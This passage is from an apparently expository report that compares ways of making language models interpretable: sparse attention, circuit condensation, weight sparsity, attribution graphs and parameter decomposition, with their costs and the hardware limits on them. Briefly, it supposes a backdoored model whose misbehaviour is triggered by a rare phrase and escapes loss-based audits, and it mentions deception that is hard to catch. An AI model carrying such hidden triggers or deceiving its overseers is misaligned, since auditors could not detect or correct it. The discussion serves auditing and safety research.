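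Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 was harder, because errors accumulated from layer to layer. The replacements had about 68% fewer nonzero weights than the original matrices, and the model's loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition and fine-tuning used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch. This comparison assumes that a dense model already exists, so it leaves out GPT-2's own pretraining. But 68% is far below the 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and nobody has shown that the method can get close to that without losing much more accuracy.

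### The original model or a new one

All four methods extract circuits from something other than the original model, and two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the original has two routes, P and Q, that each add 2 to the score of the right answer, for a total of 4 and a probability of 98%. Retraining for sparsity could remove Q and double the strength of P without changing the output. Removing P would then lower the probability to 50%, or chance, in the retrained model, but only to 88% in the original. Someone who studied only the retrained model would overestimate how much the original depends on P.

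| Method | What the circuit describes | What the researchers compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | A fine-tuned model | Loss and benchmark scores |
| Circuit Condensation | The original with an adapter | Answers, probabilities, important edges and mistakes |
| Bridges | A separate sparse model | The effect of transferring a change |
| Sparse weight decomposition | An approximation, sometimes fine-tuned | Loss, probabilities and the replaced matrix's output |

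Draye and colleagues' checks are the easiest for a sparse model to pass without sharing the original's mechanism, since both routes in the example give the same loss. They also recommend training the sparse model to match the original's probabilities, but this too constrains only the output. Researchers could test the mechanism more directly by ablating the copying circuit's nine heads in the original GPT-2 and seeing whether it stops copying. This would be simple because both versions have the same heads, but Draye and colleagues don't report doing it.

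Senthil Kumar ran the most checks. On new examples, the condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model a median of 96.5% of the time. Their probabilities matched less closely, with a median divergence of 0.215. At that divergence, a circuit gives the tokens the original would produce about 19% less probability than the original does, on a geometric average. Both figures mainly measure how well the repair step worked, because that step trains the circuits to match the original's output.

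The overlap in edges is more informative. Senthil Kumar searched the unchanged model for the circuit behind the same behaviour, and it contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% for random edges. Condensation therefore seems to keep connections that already mattered rather than create new ones. But Senthil Kumar acknowledges that the same edges may carry different information once the weights have changed.

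Another test measured how well the circuits predicted the original model's mistakes. Given one example that the original model got right and one that it got wrong, a condensed circuit was less confident about the one the model got wrong 89% of the time. A circuit from the original model, cut down to the same number of edges, was less confident about it 65% of the time. Without that cut, the figure was 98%, but in some cases the full-size circuit included the whole model.

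The most revealing check tested the condensed circuit against a known mechanism. In 2023, Wang and colleagues described how 26 heads in GPT-2 choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. One group of these heads suppresses the name that appears twice. When Senthil Kumar swapped the signal from this group between prompts, the answer changed as the description predicts 93% of the time in the condensed circuit and 64.5% of the time in the unmodified GPT-2. The published explanation therefore fits the retrained circuit better than the original model. The condensed circuit also lacks nine of the 26 heads, including three of the eight backups that take over when the main heads fail. Most likely, condensation keeps the main mechanism and removes side routes that the original uses, though Senthil Kumar cautions that circuit size may affect the comparison.

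Bridges and sparse weight decomposition avoid some of this because the unchanged dense model is still available for testing. But a sparse model can match the dense model at every bridge and still do something different between bridges. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their decomposition isn't unique, so a different starting point or number of nonzero entries could produce different units and a different circuit for the same matrix.

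A developer could avoid the problem by deploying the retrained model, since the explanation would then describe the model in use. Barez and colleagues list the need for fine-tuning as the main drawback of sparse attention, but it matters less here because a single round of fine-tuning covers every behaviour. Circuit Condensation is poorly suited to this purpose because it makes a separate model for each behaviour.

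Deploying the retrained model doesn't help someone who has to audit the original. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular rare phrase. Fine-tuning on ordinary text could weaken that behaviour or change how the model produces it, yet barely affect the average loss, so every check based on loss would pass. The auditor could compare the two models on the phrase, but would first have to know what it is.

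## What the constraints cost and whether they work at the largest scales

A constraint can make a model predict worse, require more computation, or both. The penalty ranges from a few per cent for sparse attention to a factor of hundreds for sparse weights. The table lists the largest model tested with each constraint, though some of the other figures come from smaller models. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

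| Constraint | Largest model | Performance lost | Extra computing | Interpretability result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring cost (BIMT) | Networks small enough for a laptop | Digit accuracy 98.0%, down from 98.5% | 17% more training time for game-playing agents | Circuit for closed circles uses 1.4% of connections, down from 13.7% |
| Topography | 3 billion parameters with a map added later, about 125 million from scratch | TopoLM's loss 3.08, up from 2.97 | – | Clustering score 0.48, up from 0.11 |
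| Clusterability loss | 124 million parameters | – | – | Circuits in an ordinary image network have 61% more parameters |
| Mixture of experts | At least 30 billion parameters | – | Saves computing | One unit is often nearly enough to detect a concept |
| SoLU with normalisation | About 50 billion parameters | Equals an ordinary model within 5% of its size | – | People can quickly interpret 42% of neurons, up from 33% |
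| Eight active neurons per MLP | Five layers | None (equal loss) | MLPs eight times as wide | Descriptions of neurons are right 87% of the time, up from 61% |
| Self-ablation | 3.6 million parameters | Perplexity up 13–22% | Two parallel passes in training | Circuits of 30–70 connections, down from 79 |
| Weight sparsity | 1.9 billion weights, with at most 14.8 million nonzero | None (equal loss) | 100–1,000 times | Circuits have one-sixteenth as many edges |
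| Sparse attention | 7 billion parameters | Perplexity up about 4% | One round of fine-tuning | Circuits have 1.4–4.5 times fewer heads |
| Circuit Condensation | 4 billion parameters | Perplexity up 9% (median) | About three hours on one processor per behaviour | Circuits have 8.1 times fewer edges |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because nearly every row reports a different measure. A clustering score, for example, describes a layout but doesn't measure how well anyone understands it. Even the rows that count edges use different units, because Circuit Condensation's edges join whole attention heads and MLPs. The model sizes aren't equivalent either, since adding a map to a finished three-billion-parameter model is a much easier test than training a model under a constraint from the start, as Elhage and colleagues did with SoLU.

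The columns for performance and computing are easier to reconcile, because a developer can usually make up for worse predictions with a larger training run. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the computing used in training. If so, a constraint that raises the loss from $L_0$ to $L_1$ wastes computing by a factor of about

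$$\left(\frac{L_1}{L_0}\right)^{20}$$

This comes to 2.1 for TopoLM and 1.4 for the sparse version of OLMo-7B. These are rough estimates, since the exponent varies with the data and the architecture. But they suggest that a loss increase of a few per cent is more serious than it sounds, and that the penalty for weight sparsity is still far larger than for the other constraints.

### Why chips gain little from scattered zeros

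Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use, even though 99.9% of the weights are zero and multiplying by zero is unnecessary.

The main reason is the way graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices. An H100, a widely used AI chip, does most of its arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores. The chip copies a rectangular block of weights from its main memory into a small, fast memory, the Tensor Cores multiply the whole block, and the chip writes the result back. Gao and colleagues cite figures of about 989 trillion operations per second for the Tensor Cores and about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

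Blocks can be as large as 128 × 256, or 32,768 weights. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the positions are random, such a block contains about 33 nonzero weights. The chip still moves and multiplies all 32,768. It can't save time by skipping empty blocks, because almost none are empty.

Programmers can instead store only the nonzero weights and their positions, and use the general-purpose circuits, which are about 16 times slower. Counting only the time spent on arithmetic, this should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below 1%, probably because fetching numbers from scattered places also takes time.

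A sparse model can take hundreds of times as much computation as a dense model that predicts equally well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sparse model has 2 billion weights, of which 2 million are nonzero, and it predicts as well as a dense model with 5 million weights. A chip that multiplies every weight does 400 times as much work for the sparse model as for the dense one. A chip that could skip every zero without any extra work would do less than half as much for the sparse model as for the dense one. Most of the overhead in this example therefore comes from multiplying by zeros.

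Skipping zeros is harder during training. For each weight matrix, a training step involves three large multiplications:

1. The layer multiplies its input by the weights.
2. The error signal passes back through the same weights.
3. The program multiplies the layer's inputs by the error signals to find out how each weight should change.

Training relies on three matrix multiplications of about the same size. The first two use the sparse weights, so a program could skip most of the work in them. The third multiplies two dense matrices. Only a few of its results are needed, but there is no way to tell which ones in advance, because a weight at zero may be about to grow large enough to replace a weight in use. So even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be at most three times as fast.

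Training also takes a lot of memory because the AdamW optimiser stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. A model with a billion weights needs two billion averages even if only a million weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues tried keeping only the most important averages, but this made training noticeably less effective. Their slow transition from a dense network to a sparse one would also take a lot of compute for a large model. Faster schedules gave similar losses in some of their experiments, so the slow transition may not be necessary.

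They consider most of these problems solvable and say they put research speed ahead of efficiency. But they don't expect even a purpose-built chip to close the gap, because it would need wires that could carry any weight to any arithmetic circuit, taking up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic. Brains face a similar problem, since long connections between arbitrary places take up a lot of space in tissue as well as in silicon. Weight sparsity limits the number of connections but not their length.

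### Zeros in convenient places

Chips can skip zeros more easily if the zeros follow a pattern. Recent Nvidia chips support a pattern called 2:4, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores and multiplies only two weights from each group, which at best doubles its speed. Gao and colleagues got a smaller speedup in practice. The speedup also doesn't grow as more weights become zero. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, nearly every group of four is all zeros, but the chip still processes two weights from each group, or about 500 for each nonzero weight.

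Mixtures of experts suit the hardware much better than scattered zeros do. The router skips whole experts, each made of dense blocks, so the chip can leave those blocks out of the computation entirely. A model that activates 6% of its experts does roughly 6% of the multiplications in its expert layers, although it still has to store every expert. This is why many large models use experts and almost none use scattered zeros.

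Large blocks run more efficiently on hardware, but small parts are easier to interpret. Each expert in a mixture-of-experts model is dense inside, so skipping the other experts doesn't simplify its connections. Gao and colleagues suggest building experts with sparse weights, though they have not yet shown that this works. Each token would use only a fraction of the nonzero weights, which they think would let a model have more of them in total without returning to superposition.

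Limiting the number of active neurons requires less extra computation than scattering zeros among the weights, but it still requires some. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a 2.3-fold increase in width, which covers only the step from 64 active neurons to eight. Compared with a dense model that has the same loss, their main model has eight times as many neurons in its MLPs and, once attention is included, about 5.7 times as many weights per layer. The chip also has to calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight strongest, so it can skip work only in the second half of each MLP.

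They argue that experts could supply this width without a proportional rise in computation, since developers already widen MLPs 8 to 64 times this way. But a router chooses neurons in large groups, and nobody knows whether neurons chosen like this would be equally readable. Extra width also brought diminishing returns in their experiments. With eight active neurons, 3.5% of the neurons in the main model almost never fired, and doubling the width raised that share to 22.9%.

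### Hardware with slow connections

Seet and colleagues (June 2026) treat hardware as one reason neural networks are hard to interpret. Chip makers used to gain speed by raising the clock rate, but power use rises with at least the cube of that rate, so they added more parallel processors instead to avoid overheating. Modern GPUs can also exchange huge amounts of data with almost no delay, which makes densely connected networks practical. If the links were slow and narrow, designers would have to keep most computation local and make each node do more of it.

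Their evidence that this would help is an analogy with simpler statistical models. A generalised additive model, for example, predicts

$$y=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

so a person can plot each $f_i$ and see exactly what each input contributes. Decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time, are also easy to follow. Large collections of such trees are less so, but they generally outperform deep networks on data arranged in tables. They do worse on images and text, where the inputs interact in complicated ways. Seet and colleagues accordingly claim only that localised hardware could be competitive on smaller datasets.

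They discuss several ways to build it and find serious problems with each:

- **Analogue electronics** already exist and can run networks efficiently, but they are noisy, often inefficient for training, and no more expressive than digital circuits for a given bandwidth.
- **Electrochemical devices** have the brain as a precedent, but engineers would struggle to simulate them accurately enough to give each node a well-defined function.
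- **Molecular machines**, which compute by changing the shape of rigid molecules, could be expressive, efficient and easier to simulate, but nobody has a practical way to make them.

Seet and colleagues also doubt that companies would accept worse performance for interpretability alone. They hope that localised hardware would use less energy, in which case governments could encourage it by taxing data centres that use a lot of energy.

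The argument has a weakness that better engineering wouldn't fix. Giving each node more to do moves complexity from the wiring into the nodes, and a node that computes an elaborate function is harder to describe than a ReLU. Seet and colleagues propose penalizing the model during training for every complicated interaction. That might work, but a developer could apply the same penalty when training on a GPU, so it isn't clear how much the new hardware would add. They report no experiments that would separate the effect of the hardware from that of the penalty.

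### What cost is acceptable for which use

A hundredfold overhead is far too expensive for a deployed frontier model. If a dense model costs $5 to process a million tokens, an equally capable weight-sparse one would cost $500 to $5,000. Gao and colleagues accept this and say that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. Sparse attention is more realistic because its overhead is closer to the cost differences that developers already tolerate between designs. Even so, a developer would want evidence that the explanations prevent some harm before giving up a quarter or more of its computing for them.

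A model built for study is different, because few people will use it and it doesn't have to compete. In Gao and colleagues' announcement of their work, the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so it took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations. On 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the times would be roughly as follows:

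| Computing relative to GPT-3 | Training time |
|---|---|
| Same (dense) | 1 day |
| 100 times | 3 months |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 years |

A large developer could afford the cost in the middle row but could hardly afford the one in the last row. The estimate assumes that the overhead stays the same as models grow, which nobody has tested. If a hundredfold overhead came entirely from weights set to zero, the model would also have to store more than 17 trillion weights.

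Analysis would require additional compute and human work. Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs with different settings to find the circuit for each task in each model, or 5,120 jobs for all 20 tasks in one model. Each explanation also took a day of human work. That is reasonable for 20 Python tasks, but a model like GPT-3 can do far more tasks than that.

The third possible use is to explain one dangerous behaviour in a model that is otherwise left alone, by training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves that behaviour. Gao and colleagues think the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sparse training takes more computing per token, but narrower text means fewer tokens. If one token in 1,000 is relevant, training on only those tokens with 1,000 times the usual computing per token takes about as much computing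 as training a dense model on all the text.

Training a sparse model on a narrow selection of text works best for behaviours with clear boundaries, such as refusing a request, which usually happens at an obvious point in a conversation. Deception can occur in almost any context and draws on whatever the model knows about the subject and the listener, so the selected text might leave out the most important cases. That is a more serious problem for a safety case than the expense.

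### From millions of weights to a trillion

The largest open-weight models now have about a trillion parameters, at least 10,000 times the tens of millions of nonzero weights beyond which Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable. The comparison is not exact, because a nonzero weight in a wide sparse model does more than an average weight in a dense one, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

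The best reason for optimism is that extra width improved both circuit size and predictions, which suggests to OpenAI that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. Counting the possible arrangements of weights shows why this becomes expensive. The number of bits needed to specify which $L$ of a model's $N$ weights are nonzero is roughly

$$L\log_2\frac{N}{L}+1.44\,L$$

when $L$ is much smaller than $N$. Doubling the width roughly quadruples $N$ and so adds two bits per nonzero weight. For a model with 10 million nonzero weights, each doubling adds 20 million bits of freedom, no matter how wide the model already is. On a chip that multiplies the zeros too, each doubling also quadruples the computing. Five doublings would add 100 million bits at about 1,000 times the cost. Freedom to arrange the weights is not the same as capability, but the calculation suggests that width alone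 will not take this method to the frontier.

Small models could still be useful if the same circuit patterns recur in large ones. Barez and colleagues describe a good precedent. Given a sequence such as A B C A B, many transformers predict C using two attention heads. One head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C records that B came before it. A later head attends to the position that follows the earlier B and predicts the token there, which is C. Researchers worked this out in a two-layer model without MLPs. Larger models apply the same principle in a more complicated way.

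Someone who had studied only the small model would therefore have known what to look for in the large one. But copying a repeated sequence is among the simplest things a language model does, and a small model can't contain patterns for abilities it lacks. Fully understanding GPT-3 might teach us how models store facts or keep track of who said what, but it would probably teach us much less about how a current model plans a long task.

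Automated analysis could help with size. Gao and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to automation is the lack of simple parts to describe, which sparse circuits would supply. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's automated method uses 100 candidate rules for each weight, so describing 14.8 million nonzero weights would take about 1.5 billion candidate rules. Cheap language models could feasibly write that many. The harder problem is that people would have to trust an AI system's summary of millions of rules, most of which nobody would read.

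The complexity of some behaviours may be an obstacle, in addition to the size of the model. In a comment on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could handle something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviour may have no simple description, in which case making the model sparser would not produce one.

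How worrying this is depends on the source of the complexity. A complete description of a model that stores a million facts can't be shorter than those facts, but a person could understand how the model retrieves a fact without reading them all. The more worrying case is an output that depends on thousands of weak factors that don't fall into groups a person could name. Every circuit explained so far performs a task that researchers chose for its simplicity, so these successes are weak evidence that such outputs can be explained.

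### Methods that leave the model alone

Researchers who analyse a finished model pay no cost in capability, and some of their methods already work on production models. One is the attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other on a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe a common version, Circuit Tracer, which works in four steps:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features takes its input at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.
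2. They run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs, keeping the attention patterns and normalisation fixed.
3. They calculate the direct influence of each active feature on each later one.
4. They remove the weak connections and group similar features until the graph is small enough to read.

The influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell} z_s\; v_t^{\mathsf T} J_\ell\, u_s^{\ell}$$

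where $z_s$ is how active $s$ is, $u_s^\ell$ is what it adds at layer $\ell$, $J_\ell$ carries that addition forward through the model, and $v_t$ is the direction that $t$ responds to. If $s$ has an activity of 2, and its additions at two layers contribute 0.3 and 0.1 per unit of activity, its influence on $t$ is 0.8.

An attribution graph can describe a much more capable model than any weight-sparse one, but it is a weaker explanation. The transcoder only approximates the MLPs, so the graph may leave out part of the computation. Because the method keeps the attention patterns fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. Each graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the nine-edge circuit for closing strings covers a whole task.

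Researchers would like a single map of connections that holds for every prompt, but in dense models such maps are full of connections that appear strong and do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these interference weights. They arise because features share the limited space of the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, many connections joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. If researchers could identify and remove the interference, they might recover a sparse model from a dense one without sparse training. This approach is at an even earlier stage than weight sparsity, since Turner and colleagues studied it in a transformer with one layer.

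Parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also seeks an explanation that holds across prompts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

Each piece detects one direction in its input, $v_c$, and adds one direction, $u_c$, to the output. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations in superposition. Training also minimizes the number of pieces needed on any one input.

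Unlike transcoders, parameter decomposition describes the model's own weights, applies to attention as well as MLPs, and can find pieces that span several attention heads working together. The researchers report a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders achieved, with similar interpretability. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. This is a good test of understanding, because the edit would probably have failed if the explanation were wrong. Parameter decomposition avoids the loss of capability that comes with weight sparsity, but it has not been applied to models much larger than the weight-sparse ones. The model used here has only 67 million parameters and four layers.

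Large models may need neither constraints nor decomposition to be interpretable. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, which he attributes to flaws in the architecture and weak analysis tools. He reports that 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. He also believes that people can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

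The companion study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) similarly concludes that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. This fits Arora and colleagues' results for Llama. However, Cammarata co-wrote the companion study, and both that study and his own work come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. He calls his own conclusion a working hypothesis.

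If he is right, constraints that aim to give each unit one meaning, such as SoLU, solve a problem that better architectures have mostly removed. Weight sparsity would keep more of its value, because a person who understands every neuron still has to understand the dense connections between them. The InceptionV1 result also supports one idea behind brain-like constraints, that a network's design can greatly affect how readable it is, although the helpful changes came from engineers trying to improve performance rather than from biology.

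### What frontier developers are doing

No frontier developer appears to have announced a production model in 2026 that uses a wiring cost, topography or sparse weights. This is weak evidence that none exists, because developers publish few details of their architectures. Mixtures of experts are the clear exception, and developers adopted them to reduce computation.

Interpretability teams at the large laboratories have also moved towards methods that work on existing models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into parts, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Training a new kind of model from scratch fits poorly with that timescale. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems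 without writing out their reasoning, so overseers increasingly need to monitor internal activity. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues developed weight-sparse transformers, has also shown interest in the opposite approach. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, the company held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

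A smaller company, Guide Labs, has taken built-in interpretability further, but with a constraint that doesn't resemble anything in the brain. *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces an eight-billion-parameter language model that makes its predictions through concepts a person can name, such as a topic or a style of cooking. The company reports that the model performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data. In the company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, four measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew a thousandfold, the opposite of the difficulty Gao and colleagues had. The company chose those measures, and they concern the named concepts, not the circuits that compute them. Still, the model has hundreds of times as many nonzero weights as the weight-sparse ones, and it suggests that the hundredfold overhead comes from scattered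 zeros and not from built-in interpretability in general.
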